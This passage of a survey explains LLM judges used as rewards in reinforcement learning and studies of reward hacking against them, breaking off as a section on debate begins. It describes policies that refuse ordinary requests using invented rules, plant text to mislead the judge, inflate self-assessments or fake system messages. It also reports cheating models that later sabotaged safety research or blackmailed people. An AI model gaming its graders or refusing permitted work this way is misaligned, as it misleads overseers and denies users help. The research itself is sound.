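Developers can train such a judge by reinforcement learning even when the original task has no correct answer, because they can compare its verdict with a stored label. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models apply each rubric and uses the median of their scores as the label. The judge earns reward for valid output and for matching the labels, but not for its reasoning. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but the check measures agreement with other models, which may share a mistake.

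Lambert thinks most developers do not need to train a judge, because companies already train the leading models extensively for this work. That advice suits developers who can afford a leading model, but it fits less well when a small judge has to grade millions of responses. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the scores it gave rose quickly during training, but a stronger evaluator found only limited improvement in the policies.

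### A model that judges itself

The policy can also judge its own responses. In Ou and colleagues' method, a model writes four responses to a prompt and votes four times on each of the six pairs. The 24 votes produce a ranking. Each response earns a reward based on its share of wins, and each vote earns +1 if it agrees with the ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. Both rewards train the same model, so it learns to write winning responses and to vote consistently.

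The researchers expected votes to favor long responses, so they counted a vote only when the two responses were within about 20% of each other in length, and gave more credit when the shorter one won. After a few dozen training steps, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 52.37% to 59.90%.

They also compared the method with others in which a model judges itself. When GPT-4o was the evaluator, the method's summaries had a win rate of 55% against those of a policy trained with online DPO. On creative writing, the win rate was 50.5%.

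The prompts are the only outside information in this process, so any improvement must come from the model recognising better responses than it usually writes. This is plausible if judging is easier than writing. But rewarding agreement among votes cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, and may strengthen it. Language models also evaluated the results, so the gains might partly reflect preferences the models share.

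In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy researches and writes the rubrics for its own training.

### What laboratories report

DeepSeek and NVIDIA have both described how they use generative judges in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company still uses simple rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, but has dropped conventional reward models for the rest. The policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says the model's reasoning makes the scores highly robust and that the approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The description includes no figures for the judge's errors.

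NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge. It cites research in which generative judges generalised better than Bradley–Terry reward models and so reduced the risk of reward hacking. Six months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reported that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller. Reasoning judges helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new judge from its largest model and trained it on more data.

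That judge reads a conversation and two responses, scores each response and ranks the pair. It can also assess the responses against each of the developers' principles in turn before judging them overall. Developers can change what the judge looks for by changing the principles, without retraining it. Only the overall scores serve as reward. After each round of training, NVIDIA looks for weaknesses in the policy and collects data that targets them.

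OpenAI researchers have used rubrics to examine a reward model instead of replacing it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, a method that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model's behaviour into a rubric people can read.

### Whether a more accurate judge gives a better reward

Developers can measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels on a fixed set of responses. A judge that is accurate on that set could still be a poor source of reward, because training moves the policy's responses away from it. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training policies against judges that reason and judges that do not.

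Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, as the gold evaluator. It scored about 164,000 responses to varied chatbot requests from 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. The judges without reasoning learned to output the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

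$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the gold evaluator's score and ŝ is the judge's. A judge that gives 6 where the gold evaluator gave 8 earns 0.95, and one whose output is not a valid score earns −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly. It cut malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

The team then trained three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. All the non-reasoning judges eventually gave very high scores to policies whose gold scores had collapsed. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later. The team tried a KL penalty at four weights with the largest judge, and none prevented the collapse.

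With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose along with the reward, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table shows how closely the main judges agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed test set, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' results with the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
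| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, imitated reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | High scores |

The successful judges had all learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning, but they did not always agree with it more often than the other judges did. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed most often, yet the policies trained with it ended in reward hacking, while a 4-billion-parameter judge that agreed less often led to high scores.

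The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained other 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the gold evaluator. Judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than those that wrote 200, and both did worse than the judge in the table, which wrote 982. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge also failed, though less severely than its non-reasoning counterpart.

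### High scores for refusing to answer

The high scores did not mean that the policies had become more useful. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. The policy refused an ordinary request, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success, and justified the refusal with an invented rule. It also added text designed to mislead the judge about the judge's own instructions, and an inflated self-assessment that presented the refusal as correct.

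The gold evaluator's prompt already included a warning about manipulative responses. The team rewrote the prompt several times to target this behaviour specifically, but the evaluator still did not detect it.

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on a set of difficult technical requests. A Llama policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests, close to o3 on both. The Llama policy used a related strategy. It invented requirements that its response met and the other response did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

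The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and a comparison instead of a score, so the policies were exploiting weaknesses common to more than one model. The effect was not universal, since policies based on Qwen models did less well on the benchmark.

The result also shows a limit of using a gold evaluator to measure true quality, as Gao and colleagues did. The policy learned to fool the gold evaluator without training against it. Judges that imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning may also have picked up its weaknesses, so that whatever fooled the judge fooled the evaluator too. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but it would explain why access to the reasoning mattered more than agreement on the scores.

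### When answer-only judges did better

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied creative writing. Their gold evaluator was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It gave its choice without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of new pairs.

The gold evaluator relabelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and the team trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output A or B. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking before choosing, and were trained with GRPO using a reward for correct choices. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

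The researchers trained the policies, also Qwen3 models, with online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers dropped the pair. They saved stories every ten steps for about 460 steps and used the gold evaluator's comparisons to compute an Elo rating for each policy at each stage. For each judge size, the table shows the best rating reached with an answer-only judge minus the best reached with a reasoning judge.

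| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge led in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the seven, the interval excludes zero. The intervals reflect only the choice of recorded comparisons. Each judge had only one training run per setting, and a second might have turned out differently.

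Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points against 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings come from separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.)

More training could make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate at step 250 of its own training and 82.3% accurate at step 300, but the step-250 version trained the better policy. Larger judges generally helped, including judges larger than the policy, although the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

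Raychev and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a judge's accuracy alone does not determine its effect on the policy. In DPO, each mistaken choice pushes the policy's parameters in a direction that depends on the two responses, so two judges with equal error rates can have different effects if they get different pairs wrong. Dropping pairs on which a judge contradicts itself also changes the training data. The researchers did not measure how much either effect contributed.

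### How far the gold rating can be trusted

High gold ratings again did not guarantee good writing. When the policy and the answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line. A reader might like any one of these stories but would notice the repetition after reading ten.

The gold evaluator may also have favoured the policies trained with answer-only judges. Like those judges, it was a Qwen3 model trained by imitation to choose without reasoning, so it might share some of their preferences. The researchers raise this possibility but could not test it with the data they had kept.

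Another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from the answer-only side in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with an interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. The sample is too small to confirm or rule out a moderate advantage.

### Reconciling the two studies

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Varied chatbot requests | Short stories |
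| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Verdict | Mainly a score from 0 to 9 | A choice between two stories |
| Non-reasoning judges | Imitation of gold scores | Imitation of gold choices |
| Reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | 32B Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, which only answers |
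| Judges that led to higher gold scores | Reasoning | Answer-only, in seven of eight settings |

The results for reasoning judges conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies trained their judges differently. Raychev and colleagues used GRPO alone, and when Liu and colleagues did the same, their judges also led to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues could not do this because their gold evaluator produced no reasoning. They did try imitating the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the resulting judge was only 64.7% accurate, compared with 83.2% after GRPO.

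It is harder to explain why answer-only judges did well in one study and badly in the other. The format of the verdict is probably not the reason, since Liu and colleagues saw the same collapse when a non-reasoning judge compared pairs. The KL term in DPO also seems unlikely to have prevented a collapse, since Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the weakest KL setting they tried.

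The length of training may account for part of the difference. Raychev and colleagues compared the highest points of runs that lasted about 460 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues emphasised the results at the end of much longer runs. The non-reasoning judges in the longer study also produced an early peak, and the reasoning judges' large gains came only after step 700. A step involves a different amount of training in each study, so step numbers allow only a rough comparison. Still, the creative-writing runs might also have collapsed if they had continued for longer.

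In one study, the winning judges and the gold evaluator both used reasoning to reach their verdicts, and in the other, neither did. Similarity to the evaluator could therefore explain both results, even if neither kind of judge is better in general. To test this, researchers would need to train both kinds of judge on the same task and evaluate every policy with both kinds of gold evaluator.

Both studies show that agreement with trusted labels on fixed responses is a poor predictor of which judge will train the better policy. Neither settles whether reasoning itself improves a judge's reward, because both changed the judges' training along with their format. The studies also didn't have people compare the trained policies' responses, which is the only evaluation that wouldn't depend on another model's judgments.

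## Which errors of a judge get exploited

A judge makes many kinds of mistakes, but a policy trained against it usually learns to exploit one or two of them. Testing the judge on fixed responses reveals its mistakes, but not which ones a policy will learn to exploit. Several studies from 2026 trained policies to find out.

### The known biases of judges

Many judges prefer longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, looked at pairs of responses that people had rated as equal. When a judge nevertheless picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. But two small models favoured length slightly less than people did.

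In the same test, judges favoured the response shown first and gave the same verdict in both orders only 64.8% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost no position bias in the five judges it tested, but four of them strongly preferred markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Shown 30 pairs with identical content, those four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

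Judges also tend to favour their own outputs over other models' outputs, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. Specific numbers and technical terms can have a similar effect, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists as concreteness bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which invented references swayed both LLM judges and people.

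*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) separates presentation from content by having a language model rewrite both answers to a question. In its formatting test, the model adds typeset equations and step headings to the wrong answer and converts the correct one to plain text. If a judge then picks the wrong answer more often, it is responding to the presentation.

### Why optimisation makes a bias worse

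A judge's bias may barely change the average score in a test on fixed responses. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any answer that praises itself, and one answer in a thousand does so. The bias raises the average score by 0.0005. If training teaches the policy to praise its own answer every time, the bias raises the average by the full half point, and none of that increase reflects better answers.

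A policy can only exploit a bias that depends on something it controls. It can write longer answers or sound more confident, but it cannot choose whether its answer comes first in the judge's prompt. If developers randomise the order of the answers, position bias mostly adds noise.

Policies can tolerate a fair amount of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results that supplied the reward. In one version, they inverted all the results for a group of responses with probability p. This reverses the sign of every advantage A in the group, so the average advantage becomes

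$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.2, the average training signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. Late in training, the policy scored within one percentage point of one trained without corruption, although the true loss could be nearly three points. Corrupting individual responses did more damage. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

These errors were random and changed each time the policy saw a problem. The controlled experiments did not cover a judge that always accepts the same wrong answer, which behaves differently. When the team replaced the tests with a language model that guessed whether each test would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each from a single run.

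An earlier study also found that a judge's accuracy on fixed responses was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems on which rule-based checks rejected about 14% of correct answers because of how they were written. When they added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to re-examine the rejected answers, the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning this judge made it better at recognising correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones in the fixed test, but the policy learned to exploit it and reached an average accuracy of at most 55.6%.

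### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this result by considering the policy as well as the judge. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded examples in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

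The table shows this calculation for two of their training runs, which used the same judge and 256 responses per step but started from different policies.

| Run and pattern | Share of responses | Examples per step | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: claim of authority | 2.13% | 5.5 | 61% | 3.3 |
| Run 1: unsupported explanation | 0.59% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Run 2: unsupported explanation | 1.40% | 3.6 | 90% | 3.2 |
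| Run 2: imitation system message | 1.87% | 4.8 | 30% | 1.4 |

In the first run, the judge accepted unsupported explanations more readily than claims of authority, but the policy exploited claims of authority because it produced them more often. In the second run, the policy produced imitation system messages more often than unsupported explanations, but it exploited the explanations because the judge accepted them three times as readily. Both exploits became established at about step 60.

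The full study covered 14 kinds of worthless response that had fooled judges in earlier research, including stray punctuation, random characters and bare claims of correctness. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference and supplied the only reward. A separate rule-based check recorded whether the answer was right but did not affect training.

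Without intervention, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so Lyu and colleagues seeded them by replacing some of the examples in an earlier fine-tuning stage. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the amounts so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge's error rate.

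The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Four judges supervised 24 of the runs, with each judge covering hard and easy problems from all three starting policies. The other three judges together supervised nine runs on hard problems, and the last three runs used an unseeded policy. The team recorded its exposure figures before training. It counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test responses that followed the pattern and fooled the judge with a wrong answer had risen by five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

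The policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one exploited was the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. The pattern with the highest exposure was also the first exploited in all six of the smaller follow-up runs, including the two in the table.

Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, as one would expect if a policy needs a certain number of rewarded examples to learn a pattern. In the main runs, policies did not adopt any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

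Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the original four judges, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. Ranking by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers put the exploited pattern higher only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

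Lyu and colleagues tested both judges that Huang and colleagues had compared, and their results explain the earlier puzzle about the fine-tuned judge. It was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers, but it accepted two of the worthless patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, whereas the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies from all three starting points exploited the fine-tuned judge, but policies from only one exploited the original.

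### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times in eight. GRPO's comparison within each group helps explain why exploitation occurred only on the hard ones.

Suppose an exploit fools the judge and earns a reward of 1. The table compares its advantage when the judge rejects the other seven responses and when it accepts five of them. The standard deviations use a divisor of seven, as in Lyu and colleagues' formula.

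| Accepted responses | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 6 in 8 | (1 − 0.75) / 0.463 = +0.54 | −1.62 |

The same successful trick pushes the policy more than four times as strongly in the first case. In the actual runs, the judges that policies exploited had initially accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones, so the push was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems.

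Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how well honest answers score. A trick that works 61% of the time does far better than the average response to a hard problem, but slightly worse than the average response to an easy one, so training is unlikely to make it more common on easy problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so the contrast may not be due to difficulty alone.

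A policy trained with GRPO learns little from problems it already solves, and a judge's mistakes do the most harm on the problems from which the policy could learn the most.

### How far the result applies

The evidence comes from one small policy, short training runs and 14 known patterns. Seeded patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would include by accident, but only 3% to 3.8% in the follow-up runs. Without seeding, the patterns' combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every worthless response, and the unseeded runs showed no exploitation. The study shows which seeded flaw a policy finds first, but not how often such flaws arise in ordinary training.

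Some newer judges are also harder to fool. When Lyu and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, the pattern that fooled it most often worked on only 1.5% of problems, so they did not train a policy against it.

Exploitation can begin without seeding when the task is less clear-cut. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions. The judge applying the rubrics was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in others. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that three leading models all rejected.

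With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The medical policy trained with the weaker judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. HealthBench used neither the training judge nor the three leading models.

The judges' mistakes were ordinary leniency. In about a third of them, the judge marked a criterion as met when the response met only part of it. In another third, it gave credit for something the response never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a broadly relevant passage in place of the specific claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

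These exploits may have emerged without anyone seeding them because models already produce the answers that trigger them. A model often gives a partial or vague answer to a medical question, whereas it rarely answers a mathematics question with a stray bracket. When such answers are common, even a modest false-positive rate produces many undeserved rewards.

### Why policies find some biases sooner

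Researchers who study a real judge have to infer its biases. Wang and colleagues, in their study of reward hacking with rubrics, instead built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they added a known bias to the reward. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and another looks for a chosen feature. The policy receives

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers can follow the clean score throughout training, although the policy never receives it separately. The clean score comes from an ordinary judge, so it may contain biases of its own.

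Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one of four bonuses, which rewarded particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They used each bonus in one run on general instructions and another on health questions. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, with the proxy reward rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

The team dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. It also calculated an odds ratio for the feature from the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones. For example, if 20% of good responses and 32% of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio 0.53.

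| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| General instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good responses, training on the clean part of the reward also makes the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. For a feature found mainly in poor responses, the bonus has to outweigh the lower clean scores that come with it. The order held when the team changed the size of the bonus, but six runs are too few to rule out other explanations.

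This account is consistent with the idea that exploitation depends on how often the policy produces the feature. The second judge is meant to reward the feature whenever it appears, so its frequency is the main thing that varies. An association with good answers would raise that frequency as training proceeds. The researchers attribute the two runs without hacking to the rarity of the features in those tasks, which also supports this idea.

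Finding a bias and exploiting it fully are separate steps. In five of the six runs, the feature spread rapidly after onset, but layout spread slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the starting model produced the other three at least 95% of the time but the layout only 66% of the time.

The exploits damaged the skills that the training was supposed to improve. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training on health questions. Training raised its score to 47.4 without added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, which a language model scores, some of the affected policies showed little decline, so a test that relies on another judge could have missed the problem.

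### Steering training away from narrow exploits

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that requires no list of exploits. It argues that many exploits depend on an exact form of response, such as an odd arrangement of brackets that confuses the judge. Such an exploit sits on a narrow peak of reward, because a small change to the policy would lose the reward. A good policy should keep most of its reward after a small change.

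Their method therefore favours flatter regions. If J(θ) is the average reward of a policy with parameters θ, training aims for

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes the steepness of the reward, and γ sets its weight. To estimate its effect, the training program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient on the same responses and compares the two. In one setup, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

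To test the method against a judge, the team trained two Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, read each response alongside the correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' true accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7 | 1.9 |
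| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Automatic check, no safeguard | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Automatic check, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a safeguard, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, and the judge's scores did not reflect this loss. The policies trained without a safeguard had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty at both sizes, but an automatic check gave better results. The figures for the larger policy appear to come from single runs.

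The method cannot remove an error that covers a wide range of responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could steer a policy towards a broad region where the judge is wrong, although they did not see this happen. A judge's preference for long or agreeable answers might create such a region, because a slightly shorter or less agreeable answer would still score well. The mathematical argument also relies on responses varying continuously, as a robot's movements do, but text consists of separate tokens.

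### The limits of patching one flaw at a time

Developers can instead block an exploit once they have found it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. It exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later.

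In three of the six follow-up runs, the second seeded pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Once the first exploit filled most groups, a pattern that fooled the judge more reliably had an advantage. Blocking the first exploit may therefore delay exploitation only briefly, and exposure measured before training cannot predict everything that follows.

Patching an exploit can also leave its cause in place. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated rules for matters such as drug patents and credit cards, and added constraints as the models being trained found loopholes. Over 100 rounds of training, the models kept finding more. Later exploits often worked in the same way as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the new constraints. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CHERRL, calls fixing features one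 at a time an unsustainable game of "whack-a-mole".

Replacing the judge can help more. Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both tested xVerify, a small judge trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. In Lyu and colleagues' study, it accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. However, xVerify had the easier task of comparing a short answer with a reference. When Liu and colleagues used non-reasoning judges on open-ended requests, all of them led to reward hacking.

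Even a perfect judge cannot make up for what a rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare the starting model with a policy trained under their better judge. The judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content.

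If some exploits are likely to get through, developers need a way to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that does not use a judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the policy scored highest with the three leading models. With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point.

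### Effects beyond the task

Learning to exploit a reward may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests later cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the general effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In later tests, which included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague, misbehaviour increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, so it may be partly caused by what cheating implies about the model's character.

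That remedy is not yet reliable. Jose and Stastny report that another replication found no measurable benefit from it. When they used about 56,000 artificial documents to instil the same idea beforehand, the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking but became more misaligned after learning to cheat. The models in both their experiments and Anthropic's cheated on automatic tests. These experiments did not test whether a model would change in the same way if it learned to exploit a judge's preference for confident or well-formatted answers.

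## How debate turns an argument into a reward

A model trained with a single judge and no opponent earns full reward for a flawed answer if the judge overlooks the flaw. Debate adds a second model, which earns reward by showing the judge what is wrong with the first model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for training models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

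In the version of debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge then picks the winner. The verdict gives the two models opposite rewards, and training adjusts both to win more often. Irving and colleagues intended the judge to be human, but because people's time is expensive, they expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates.

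"Debate" can also mean having several copies of a model discuss a user's question and vote, to get a better answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge. In the 2018 proposal, debate happens during training, and the finished model answers without debating. Kenton and colleagues likewise keep only the proposer's first response and discard the rest of the debate.

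### One wrong number in a calculation

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3, 5 or 7. The proposer adds the multiples of each, subtracts the multiples of 15, 21 and 35 to correct for double counting, and adds back the multiples of 105:

$$333 + 200 + 142 - 66 - 48 - 28 + 9 = 542$$

The method is right, and a hurried judge might accept the answer. The critic objects to one of the seven counts, claiming that the range contains 47 multiples of 21, not 48. The proposer replies that 1,000 divided by 21 is 47.6, which rounds to 48. The critic points out that the 48th multiple is 21 × 48, or 1,008, which is outside the range.

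The judge can now settle the dispute with one multiplication, without checking the other six counts or knowing that the right answer is 543. The critic's first objection narrowed the dispute from the whole solution to one count, and its second to one product.

A critic that attacks a correct count has the same difficulty as a proposer that defends a wrong one. If the critic claimed there were 67 multiples of 15, the proposer could answer that 15 × 67 is 1,005.

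The simplest payoffs depend only on the verdict:

| | Judge accepts the solution | Judge rejects the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | +1 | −1 |
| Critic's reward | −1 | +1 |

If the judge accepts with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is 2p − 1 and the critic's is 1 − 2p. An objection that lowers p from 0.7 to 0.1 therefore cuts the proposer's expected reward from +0.4 to −0.8. The rewards in the table don't depend on whether the solution is correct, so a critic that persuades the judge to reject a correct solution also earns +1.

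### Why honesty might win

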